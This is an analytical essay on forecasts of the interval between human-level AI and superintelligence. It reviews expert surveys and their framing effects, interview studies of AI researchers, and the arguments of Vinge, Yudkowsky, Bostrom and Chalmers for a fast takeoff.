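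The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Press reports and the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary instead presented the 23% for the rapid scenario as the chance of rapid progress. After a reader pointed out the difference, the Institute reworded its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The distinction matters because experts with different expectations can give the same answer. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a change so obvious that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Both should answer 23%, but the first is certain that most of the panel will not choose "rapid".

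Even with a clear probability for this scenario, we would know little about the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, since AI could have reached human level in 2027 or a month before the end of 2030.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another round of questions, designed to draw out forecasts on whether AI that helps to develop AI will produce an explosion of capabilities. The questions covered AI research itself, the hiring and market value of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres. Answers to such questions can show whether a panellist expects the feedback loop to start, but turning them into a number of years requires further assumptions.

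In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These dates give a possible start for the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, but the panel gave no date for superintelligence.

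For another question in the same wave, panellists spread their probability over a ten-level scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, the experts put 11% on the highest level, a change comparable to the rise of humans, and 24% on the next, comparable to agriculture. The AGI forecasts imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% that AGI will exist by 2039. If only something like superintelligence could change society as much as the rise of humans did within fourteen years, the panel seems to think superintelligence would follow very soon in roughly half of the cases where AGI comes that early.

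This inference is loose because it combines an average with medians, and because some panellists may think AGI alone would deserve the highest level. But it suggests that experts who expect AGI late on average needn't expect a long gap if it comes early.

The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress a little. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is one data point, and it concerns progress towards human-level AI, not beyond it.

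### What researchers told interviewers

These forecasts explain little about why people disagree. To look for the reasons, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

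The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and how their own expectations compared with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year. They did not ask how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. All but two participants were comfortable treating an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but they differed widely on how quickly it would happen.

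Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 researchers must have expressed both the worry and the doubts. Because a risk can be among the most serious without being likely, we can't infer how many researchers expect a short interval from how many named the risk.

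The most common technical doubt, raised in 11 interviews, was that computing power would run short. Five participants mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since producing many ideas is easy. If they are right, AI could write all the code and run all the experiments, but progress would still be limited by human speed because people would have to choose the experiments.

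The same obstacle could also make the change more abrupt once machines overcame it. One company researcher argued that a model's ability to judge its own answers is a threshold beyond which human time would no longer limit research. Another thought that self-improvement is already happening gradually, and that people wrongly imagine it as something that someone will one day get working.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through a series of small improvements. Academics more often saw large obstacles that would require new concepts, and they were more sceptical about explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

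Company researchers attributed their confidence to what they had seen. One recalled that arguments from a few years earlier about what AI would be unable to do had turned out to be false. They also said that their managers encourage discussion of recursive improvement, while some academics barely think about it. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to a culture in which, as one professor put it, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another academic said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being thought a crackpot.

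Each side also had an explanation for the other's error. Sceptics noted that AI companies depend on investors and so have a motive to exaggerate. Company researchers mentioned that firm believers tend to leave academia for the companies, which would divide opinion between the two groups even if working at a company taught people nothing new. Fear of ridicule or of losing funding could keep academics from examining the argument properly.

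Most of these reasons bear more on whether and when AI will automate research than on what would follow. People at the companies had watched critics be wrong about language models for five years, which is a fair reason to expect further progress. But none of them had yet seen a machine as good as themselves take over the research, and the failed predictions that academics remember aren't evidence about that either.

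Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections and other participants' recommendations, and the researchers sought out contrary views, so the counts don't show how common each view is in the profession. Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. For the charts that compare the groups, the team had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, classify each participant's position from the transcript. Anthropic is also one of the five companies in the study. That probably did little harm, but a human check of only 25 transcripts would have taken little effort.

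The uncertainty shows in the paper's two counts of participants who expected companies to use AI that can do AI research internally rather than release it. The abstract gives 17 out of 25 for a broad version of this view, while the body of the paper counts half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Those participants thought that a company would not want to help its competitors, and that scarce computing power might be worth more in its own research than in serving customers. If companies kept such systems to themselves, the public might first hear of human-level AI when something much better already existed, and the interval to superintelligence would look shorter than it had been.

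## How the way of asking shapes the answer

Small changes in a survey question can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades, which is longer than most proposed gaps between human-level AI and superintelligence. The surveys also asked about only two points in time after human-level AI, and most of the people invited didn't reply. Although the results are good evidence of how much researchers disagree, they are a poor guide to how long the gap would be.

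### Two descriptions of nearly the same milestone

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some participants when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined by tasks, and others when they expected full automation of labour, which it defined by occupations. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The gap is much smaller for the earliest plausible dates, with the 2023 respondents giving a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

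*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this difference as a framing effect. But it uses Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. A long wait between HLMI and the automation of every job would be reasonable under that definition, but it is very hard to justify under the one Grace's team used.

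Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group also had to answer more questions before forecasting full automation. They first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about machines in general.

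Asking about particular occupations first can greatly lower forecasts of human-level AI. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, the median chance given for human-level performance within twenty years was 10% when the question was about all tasks directly, and 0.01% when questions about particular occupations came first. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years and of an automated AI researcher within 50, although HLMI must be able to do AI research.

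If someone estimated the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence by subtracting one survey date from another, an error of 69 years would hide a true interval of two years, or of twenty. The survey teams instead asked about the interval directly. Wording can still affect the answers, because a direct question may or may not bring hard cases to mind.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

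A forecasting survey can name a probability and ask for a year ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?"), or name a year and ask for a probability ("how likely is HLMI within 20 years?"). Anyone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both. Grace's team randomly assigned each participant one format. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any statistical processing.

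| Question in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who answered in probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves reached 50% after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

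Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They report that people asked for years gave forecasts 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities. But their regression uses the logarithm of the number of years, so its coefficient of −0.57 means that the forecasts were e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57 times as long, or about 43% shorter. That is a slightly smaller effect than the halving in 2023.

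Nobody has shown why this happens or which format produces better forecasts. One possible reason is that sceptics asked for a probability can easily write 2%, but when asked when the chance reaches 50%, they must name a year unless they are willing to write "never", which few people like to do.

The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by AI Impacts asked about the interval only by asking for probabilities, a format that tends to produce later dates. If the format affected these answers as much as it affects HLMI dates, a survey that asked "how many years after HLMI?" would have found a typical interval of about eleven years, rather than the 22 inferred from the later AI Impacts surveys. This is a guess, since no survey has tried both formats. But it might explain part of the difference between the surveys and Metaculus, where forecasters give a number of months and the median is 28 months.

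The occupation wording suggests an error in the other direction. Even odds of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within thirty years together imply at least a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) of such machines by 2077, assuming the 60% also holds if HLMI comes early. But the participants who estimated the chance of full automation by 2073 gave a median of 10% and a mean of 25%. Machines vastly better at all professions are harder to build than machines slightly better at them, so they should be less likely by about the same date. If AI Impacts had asked people to think about surgeons and truck drivers before asking about the interval, the 60% might have been much lower.

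### What two points leave out

If the yearly chance of superintelligence is constant, the two-year answer alone implies a typical wait. Suppose the chance over two years is 10%. Thirty years contain fifteen such periods, so the chance within thirty years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%. The wait reaches even odds after t years, where

0.9^(t/2) = 0.5

which gives t ≈ 13. The table does the same for the other two-year medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey and sets the results beside the thirty-year medians that each group really gave.

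| Chance within 2 years | Implied chance within 30 years | Implied median wait | Thirty-year medians, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 27 years | Greek AI association 55%, most-cited authors 50% |
| 10% | 79% | 13 years | All respondents 75%, philosophy and theory conference 60% |
| 15% | 91% | 8.5 years | AGI conferences 90% |

Three of the four groups gave thirty-year estimates within four percentage points of the constant-chance figure. The philosophers and theorists were well below it. So were respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, who also gave a 10% chance for two years but only 50% or 60% for thirty.

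A constant chance fits the answers well, but it would be an odd thing to believe about AI. It implies that someone who has already waited ten years for superintelligence should expect the remaining wait to be as long as it seemed on the first day. In an intelligence explosion, the chance should be high at first or rise steeply once the process starts. If progress depends on long work on stubborn obstacles, the chance should start low and rise later. Perhaps some respondents had no theory and simply gave a longer period a proportionately larger chance.

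The table also shows how much rounding matters. Nearly everyone answers such questions in round numbers. All nine figures Adamczewski lists for the years until full automation (low, middle and high answers at three probabilities) are multiples of five. A respondent who thinks the probability is 7% may write 5%, which implies a median wait of 27 years, or 10%, which implies 13. A survey that relies on small, rounded probabilities therefore can't distinguish a typical gap of one decade from a gap of nearly three.

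The medians have another problem, which is that they needn't describe anyone. Imagine a survey with three respondents.

| Invented respondent | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expects slow but fairly sure progress | 2% | 90% |
| Expects an early explosion or else a very long wait | 10% | 20% |
| Thinks a fast explosion about as likely as not | 45% | 75% |
| Median | 10% | 75% |
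| Mean | 19% | 62% |

The two-year median comes from the second person and the thirty-year median from the third. Nobody in the survey gave both 10% and 75%, and nobody's answers come close to fitting a constant chance, yet the two medians together nearly fit one. I chose the numbers to have the same medians and means that Müller and Bostrom published for all their respondents, and the standard deviations are close too. We therefore can't tell from their summary figures whether the field consists mostly of moderates or of camps with opposite theories. We could tell from the individual answers, because they show which pair of probabilities each person gave.

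The surveys provide no information about the shortest proposed gaps. If a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years is spread evenly over that time, the chance is about 0.1% in the first week and about 0.4% in the first month. But someone who sees a 10% chance of a takeoff within a week, and almost no chance of one in the rest of the two years, would also answer 10%. Even if Müller and Bostrom had asked about the first week, respondents could not have chosen an answer between 0% and 1%, because the menu offered only whole percentages.

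Metaculus forecasters can spread their probability over the whole range of gaps, and their forecasts do not match a constant chance of superintelligence arriving each month. When their median was about 30 months, they put 1.2% on a gap of less than a day and 12.1% on a gap of more than fifty years. A constant chance would have given 0.08% and about one in a million. If AI researchers are at all similar, the survey's two points don't capture the very short and very long gaps that much of the dispute is about.

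A question about days would have its own difficulties, because estimates of very small probabilities are especially easy to influence. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI, and their answers were nearly a million times as high in one format as in another. The estimates were much lower when the researchers gave examples of other unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers might be harder to sway because they are used to numbers.

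The result also depends on how the answers are combined. If one expert gives a takeoff within a week a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%. Adamczewski discusses an alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 1%. Unlike the ordinary average, it clearly distinguishes someone who thinks an event very unlikely from someone who thinks it nearly impossible, but it also lets one overconfident person drag the result down.

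### Who replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that it was biased, that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that even formulating such questions was "a waste of time". If many others declined for similar reasons, the results overstate how seriously researchers take the idea of a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

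Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether the people who hadn't replied to their survey expected HLMI later than those who had. They picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. The three who did gave dates that didn't suggest nonrespondents expect HLMI later, but three people are too few to settle the question, and those who reply after a fourth email may differ from those who still don't. The check also covered only the date of HLMI, not the interval between HLMI and superintelligence.

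The AGI participants made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and their high answers raised the overall thirty-year median.

Some respondents may not have accepted the question's premise. About 30 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" on a list of research approaches to HLMI, but only seven said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. So at least 23 people must have either given a date for something they had just called unreachable or skipped the date. It's hard to know what such a person means by a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years.

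Offering "never" as an answer may change the results. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 people who voted chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years". Participants in the 2009 AGI conference gave even odds that AI would do Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions were worded differently, but much of the gap must come from who was asked.

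The 15% response rate in 2023 was not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that put the expected rate at about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Participants answered almost every question they saw. The question they skipped most often, left blank by one in ten of those who saw it, asked in how many years machines could replace AI researchers. That question bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than most of the others.

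People who have thought more about the subject answer differently, at least about outcomes. Among those who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad result, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may have changed their views, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. The published breakdowns don't show whether the two groups also disagreed about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, so we can't say how much the 10% and 60% figures would change if everyone had thought the question through.

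### Expertise and interests

AI researchers know how current systems work and which methods have recently failed. Forecasting the interval also requires estimating how fast companies can build chips and power stations, how investors will behave, and how often trends of this kind continue. Grace and colleagues point out that their participants were experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast badly even in their own subjects. They still think researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, which seems fair, since no other group knows both fields well.

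The answer can depend a great deal on who is asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a METR pilot study in which the experts' median probability that the pace of AI progress would triple was two and a half times the superforecasters'.

Researchers' interests could also bias their answers. Staff at AI companies often own shares, and the company that builds the first human-level AI may be enormously valuable if superintelligence would quickly follow. This gives staff a reason to believe in a short gap, though that belief also encourages regulation. An academic whose career rests on problems that need new concepts has a reason to expect a long gap, because a short one would make much of that work pointless.

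The survey data show little sign of this. Zhang's team found that academics gave slightly later dates for human-level AI than other researchers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2023, people in industry and people in academia both gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But "industry" in these surveys includes many people who don't work at the leading AI companies, and neither comparison is about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

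Interests probably matter most where there is least evidence. Field and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed largely agreed on how AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which is roughly where the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence begins.

### How earlier predictions turned out

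No forecast of the interval can be tested yet, because human-level AI, as the surveys define it, does not exist. The only track record is for predictions about when AI would reach human level or pass some milestone on the way.

Long-range predictions about AI have a poor record. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. In the results reproduced by Müller and Bostrom, about three-fifths of the answers were fifty years or less, or 2022 at the latest. Those answers were wrong on nearly any definition. Müller and Bostrom cite a 2014 review by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh in warning that AI predictions are often inaccurate. They add that the predictions tend to cluster at about 25 years away, whenever one asks.

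This should make us a little suspicious of the surveys' typical interval of about two decades. People may say "twenty-five years or so" about anything that seems possible but that nobody can yet see how to achieve, because it is far enough off that nobody expects to see the steps and near enough to be interesting. The surveys also offered thirty years as the longer horizon, which could have encouraged such an answer.

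Individuals' forecasts are also less stable than the averages suggest. In 2019 Zhang's team recontacted the people who had answered the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined date for even odds of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, so in a little over three years the milestone had receded by fourteen. With so few people the change was not statistically significant. Still, among the full samples the date moved by only two years, from 2058 to 2060, and anyone who saw only those figures would have thought that opinion was standing still. (The 2016 date differs from the one that AI Impacts published because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by another method.)

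Forecasts of nearer milestones have erred in both directions. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would beat professional players at all Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark in March 2020. Researchers surveyed in 2019, about six months before that announcement, had said 2024. AI also beat top poker players about two years before the date the 2016 group had given. Milestones that have already happened will naturally include the ones that came early, so these examples may make researchers look more cautious than they were. Over the whole list, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted only two, which was within the forecasts' uncertainty range of one to seven.

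More recent evidence suggests that experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2024 a major annual report on AI listed competition mathematics among the subjects in which machines trailed people, and three months later a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have been too cautious about software tasks in 2026. Two cases don't establish a general bias, and both concern tests with clear right answers, where AI has tended to improve fastest.

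Zhang's team found no significant correlation between respondents' forecasts of near-term milestones and their forecasts of human-level AI. Someone who expected AI to master video games early was not noticeably more likely to expect human-level AI early. A good record on near-term milestones may therefore be a weak reason to trust someone's forecast of human-level AI, and it is probably an even weaker reason to trust their forecast of what happens afterward.

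### What surveys are useful for

Without surveys, people would judge expert opinion by the experts who talk most. Murphy and colleagues started their panel because there was little systematic work on the full range of views, despite conflicting public claims by experts and companies. A survey reaches people who never give interviews, and everyone answers the same questions. The average of many noisy guesses can also be more accurate than most of them, but averaging doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

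The spread of answers is a real finding, and researchers seem not to know about it. In 2016, more than half of the researchers AI Impacts asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, 44% still thought so. Yet when Grace's team asked that year for the chance of HLMI within twenty years, about one in seven said 4% or less and about as many said 75% or more. Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of answers along with any average. He also found that the 2047 date for HLMI has received far more publicity than the much later date for full automation.

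Surveys can also expose false claims of consensus about the interval. The median chance given to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI has been 10% in every survey, which is evidence against the claim that experts expect it within months. The claim that no serious researcher expects it so soon is also doubtful, because a minority gave answers high enough to raise the mean to 19% in 2012–13.

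## The case for days, weeks or months

The case for a very short interval rests on things that software can do and people can't, such as running at higher speed, making copies of itself and rewriting its own design. Most of the writers who made this case famous argue that superintelligence might follow human-level AI within days, not that it will. They also argue that a wait of decades is unlikely. Days or weeks would be enough only if nearly all the work between the two milestones is thinking, with very little building, testing or waiting.

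### Who expects days, and who only allows for them

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, came closest to predicting days. He imagined the first superhuman machine waking up and asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He answered that we will be in the post-human era, but he gave no calculation and wrote that he had only analogies to offer, such as the rise of humankind. His notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), list "soft takeoffs", in which the transition takes years, alongside hard ones.

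Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a much more detailed defence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pictured an AI that starts improving itself and doesn't level off. He wrote that the time before it deserved to be called superintelligent "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He included seconds because a processor performs billions of operations in each one. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky online in 2008, later described Yudkowsky's picture in *When Is "Soon"?* as a machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. A weekend is at the short end of the range Yudkowsky gave in 2013, and he didn't say in that paper that the short end was the most likely.

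Yudkowsky also argued that slow designs don't matter much. A particular AI might need centuries to become superintelligent, but other projects would keep trying different designs until one improved quickly. This is a good reason to look at the fastest route rather than the average one, but the argument is weaker if every route needs the same scarce resource, such as chips.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That conclusion doesn't require AI to go from human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, so someone can agree with the book without expecting a short interval.

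Bostrom admitted that a takeoff of hours or days has no precedent outside myth and religion, but he still thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. His moderate class covers months and years, so even a three-year takeoff would fit his view. He gave no separate probability for a takeoff of days.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

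Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. In this invented example, a human-level system scores 100 and needs to reach 200.

| Situation | Effort per month | Effort needed per point | Points gained per month | Time to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human level | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
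| Ten times the effort | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 month |
| Each point ten times easier | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 month |
| Both changes | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 days |
| Ten times the effort, each point ten times harder | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 months |

Bostrom expected the effort to rise in two stages. First, people would put more money and staff into a system that had reached human level. Later the system would reach what he called the crossover and start doing most of the work of improving itself. Each gain would then add to the effort behind the next one.

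He illustrated this with a system whose power doubles every 18 months while people do the work. The first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months because the system is now contributing. Its power is a thousand times greater 17.9 months after the crossover, and the equation gives infinity at 18 months. Solving the equation gives about 15.5 months for the system to become ten times as powerful, but only a week for it to go from a hundred times to a thousand.

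So Bostrom's worked example, which he offered only as an illustration, is a moderate takeoff with a very fast final stretch. Its times are proportional to the initial doubling time, so the whole process would last 18 days only if the system's power were already doubling every 18 days before it began to help improve itself. The example also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work until the system reaches physical limits.

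The ratio holds by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change, and he didn't measure either. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, complained about this, noting that effort on promising projects rises all the time and that such projects don't usually come to rival the rest of the world.

### Why delays matter

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, to explain what separates a slow chain reaction from an explosive one. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same gain per round, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

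Although he didn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI, it shows why defenders of a short interval stress improvements that take effect immediately, such as better code or rented computers, over those that need a new chip factory. An AI could make large gains from each round of research and still take years to reach superintelligence if every round included a long wait.

### Thinking faster

A neuron can fire perhaps a few hundred times a second, while a processor does billions of operations. Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times as fast as ours, which would live through a year in 32 seconds. If human researchers would need fifteen years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, researchers a hundred times as fast would need 55 days, and researchers a million times as fast would need eight minutes.

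This assumes that everything speeds up together. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that if a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Fifteen years would then shrink to at least a year and a half, however fast the machines think. To fit the fifteen years into a week, the steps that can't be sped up would have to take less than a week in total.

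Yudkowsky replied that most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time limits them more than equipment does. Telescopes and particle accelerators, by contrast, run around the clock, and astronomers who worked faster would mostly wait longer for telescope time. The test is sensible, but AI research is probably more like astronomy. AI companies keep their chips running at night, and the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned scarce computing power more often than any other technical obstacle.

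He also suggested that if thought alone could predict the structure of proteins, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon and provide much faster ways of acting on the world. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, and no molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute him, since he had a far more capable and general system in mind. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so it is a poor example of what thought can do without experiments.

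Speed alone may also not be enough. Vinge himself called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight.

### Copies and spare hardware

Training a human expert takes decades, whereas copying a program takes only as long as moving the files. If the first human-level AI can do AI research, its owner could have thousands of equally good researchers working the same day, provided there are enough computers to run the copies and enough separate tasks to give them.

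Yudkowsky thought that running more copies of an AI was the least valuable use of computing power. Many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, so a hundred people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten years.

The number of possible copies depends on what Bostrom called the hardware overhang, the existing computers that could run the new software very fast or in many copies. An overhang could arise if engineers lacked one key insight for years while chips kept improving. Once someone had it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. Vinge expected something similar, because he thought the software would be the tricky part and would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. The time saved could be as long as the hardware had already existed, perhaps a decade or more.

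Bostrom noted that the owner of a system that runs on a personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, but that expanding one that needs a supercomputer would cost far more. Today's leading systems are of the second kind, so a sudden thousandfold expansion would be hard. Still, training a model takes much more computing than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the first human-level AI could run many copies as soon as training ended.

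He also described an overhang of knowledge. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read much faster, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Language models did roughly that, taking in much of the web on the way to their present abilities, so the first human-level system will already have had that gain. The same objection applies to cheap hardware, which developers would presumably have bought earlier. Another participant replied that an AI below some threshold might be unable to use these resources at all, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain the threshold.

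### A narrow human range

Yudkowsky has argued that a dull person and Einstein may be almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to think of the two as far apart. An AI that climbs this scale steadily would look stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range in a month or so.

Suppose AI takes fifty years to get from the level of a mouse to that of the least able adult, and the gap between the least and most able adults is a hundredth as large. At a steady pace, AI would cross that gap in six months. This assumes that ability lies on a single scale and that progress doesn't slow near the human level, where developers run out of human examples to train it on.

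The argument also implies that if superintelligence means being as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse, reaching it would take about another fifty years at the same pace. A narrow human range therefore gives a short interval only if "far beyond human" means far compared with the differences between people. Otherwise, something else has to speed up progress.

### Rewriting its own methods

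Yudkowsky guessed that larger or faster minds are worth more than additional minds, and that better-designed minds are worth most of all, since no number of chimpanzees can do what a human does. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought most of the difference in ability comes from how human brains are designed.

Evolution was his main evidence. He saw no sign that each improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before, though natural selection has no foresight and stayed equally weak throughout. This is evidence that improvements didn't get much harder to find below the human level. A designer that became better with each improvement should make the same progress faster and faster. He had less evidence about progress above the human level, mainly the many known flaws in human reasoning, which suggest that there is room to improve.

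Small gains would be enough for a fast takeoff if they came quickly. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the hourly gains compound, the second grows more than six-thousandfold in a year. But the AI would have to find a new improvement every hour for a year. Changing a model's basic design now usually means training a new model, which can take months. For a takeoff to happen in days, an AI would have to improve itself without training a new model, or train one very quickly.

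### AlphaGo Zero

The favourite precedent for such speed is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After three days it beat that version 100 games to none.

The program went from random moves to well beyond the best humans in less time than many people take to learn Go properly. Centuries of study had evidently not brought human players close to the best possible play, and the program's improvement did not slow as it passed them. This supports the idea that the range of human ability is narrow, at least in Go.

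But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and the rules determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play millions of games in three days and learn from every result. Nobody has a simulator that predicts how a new AI design will turn out. An AI has to train the new system and then judge whether it is better, and for general intelligence that judgment is disputed. The precedent fits best where a machine can try things with little time and computing power and score them automatically, as when it makes a program run faster.

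AlphaGo Zero didn't improve its own learning method, which people had written and which stayed the same throughout the run. Progress was slower across successive versions than within that one run. An earlier AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and DeepMind's staff spent the next five months improving it before it beat Lee Sedol.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as explicit premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he defined as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

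1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step holds unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Only the second and third premises concern the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, so a forty-year interval would strictly be consistent with his conclusion. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, and noted that some would say days for the step from AI+ to AI++.

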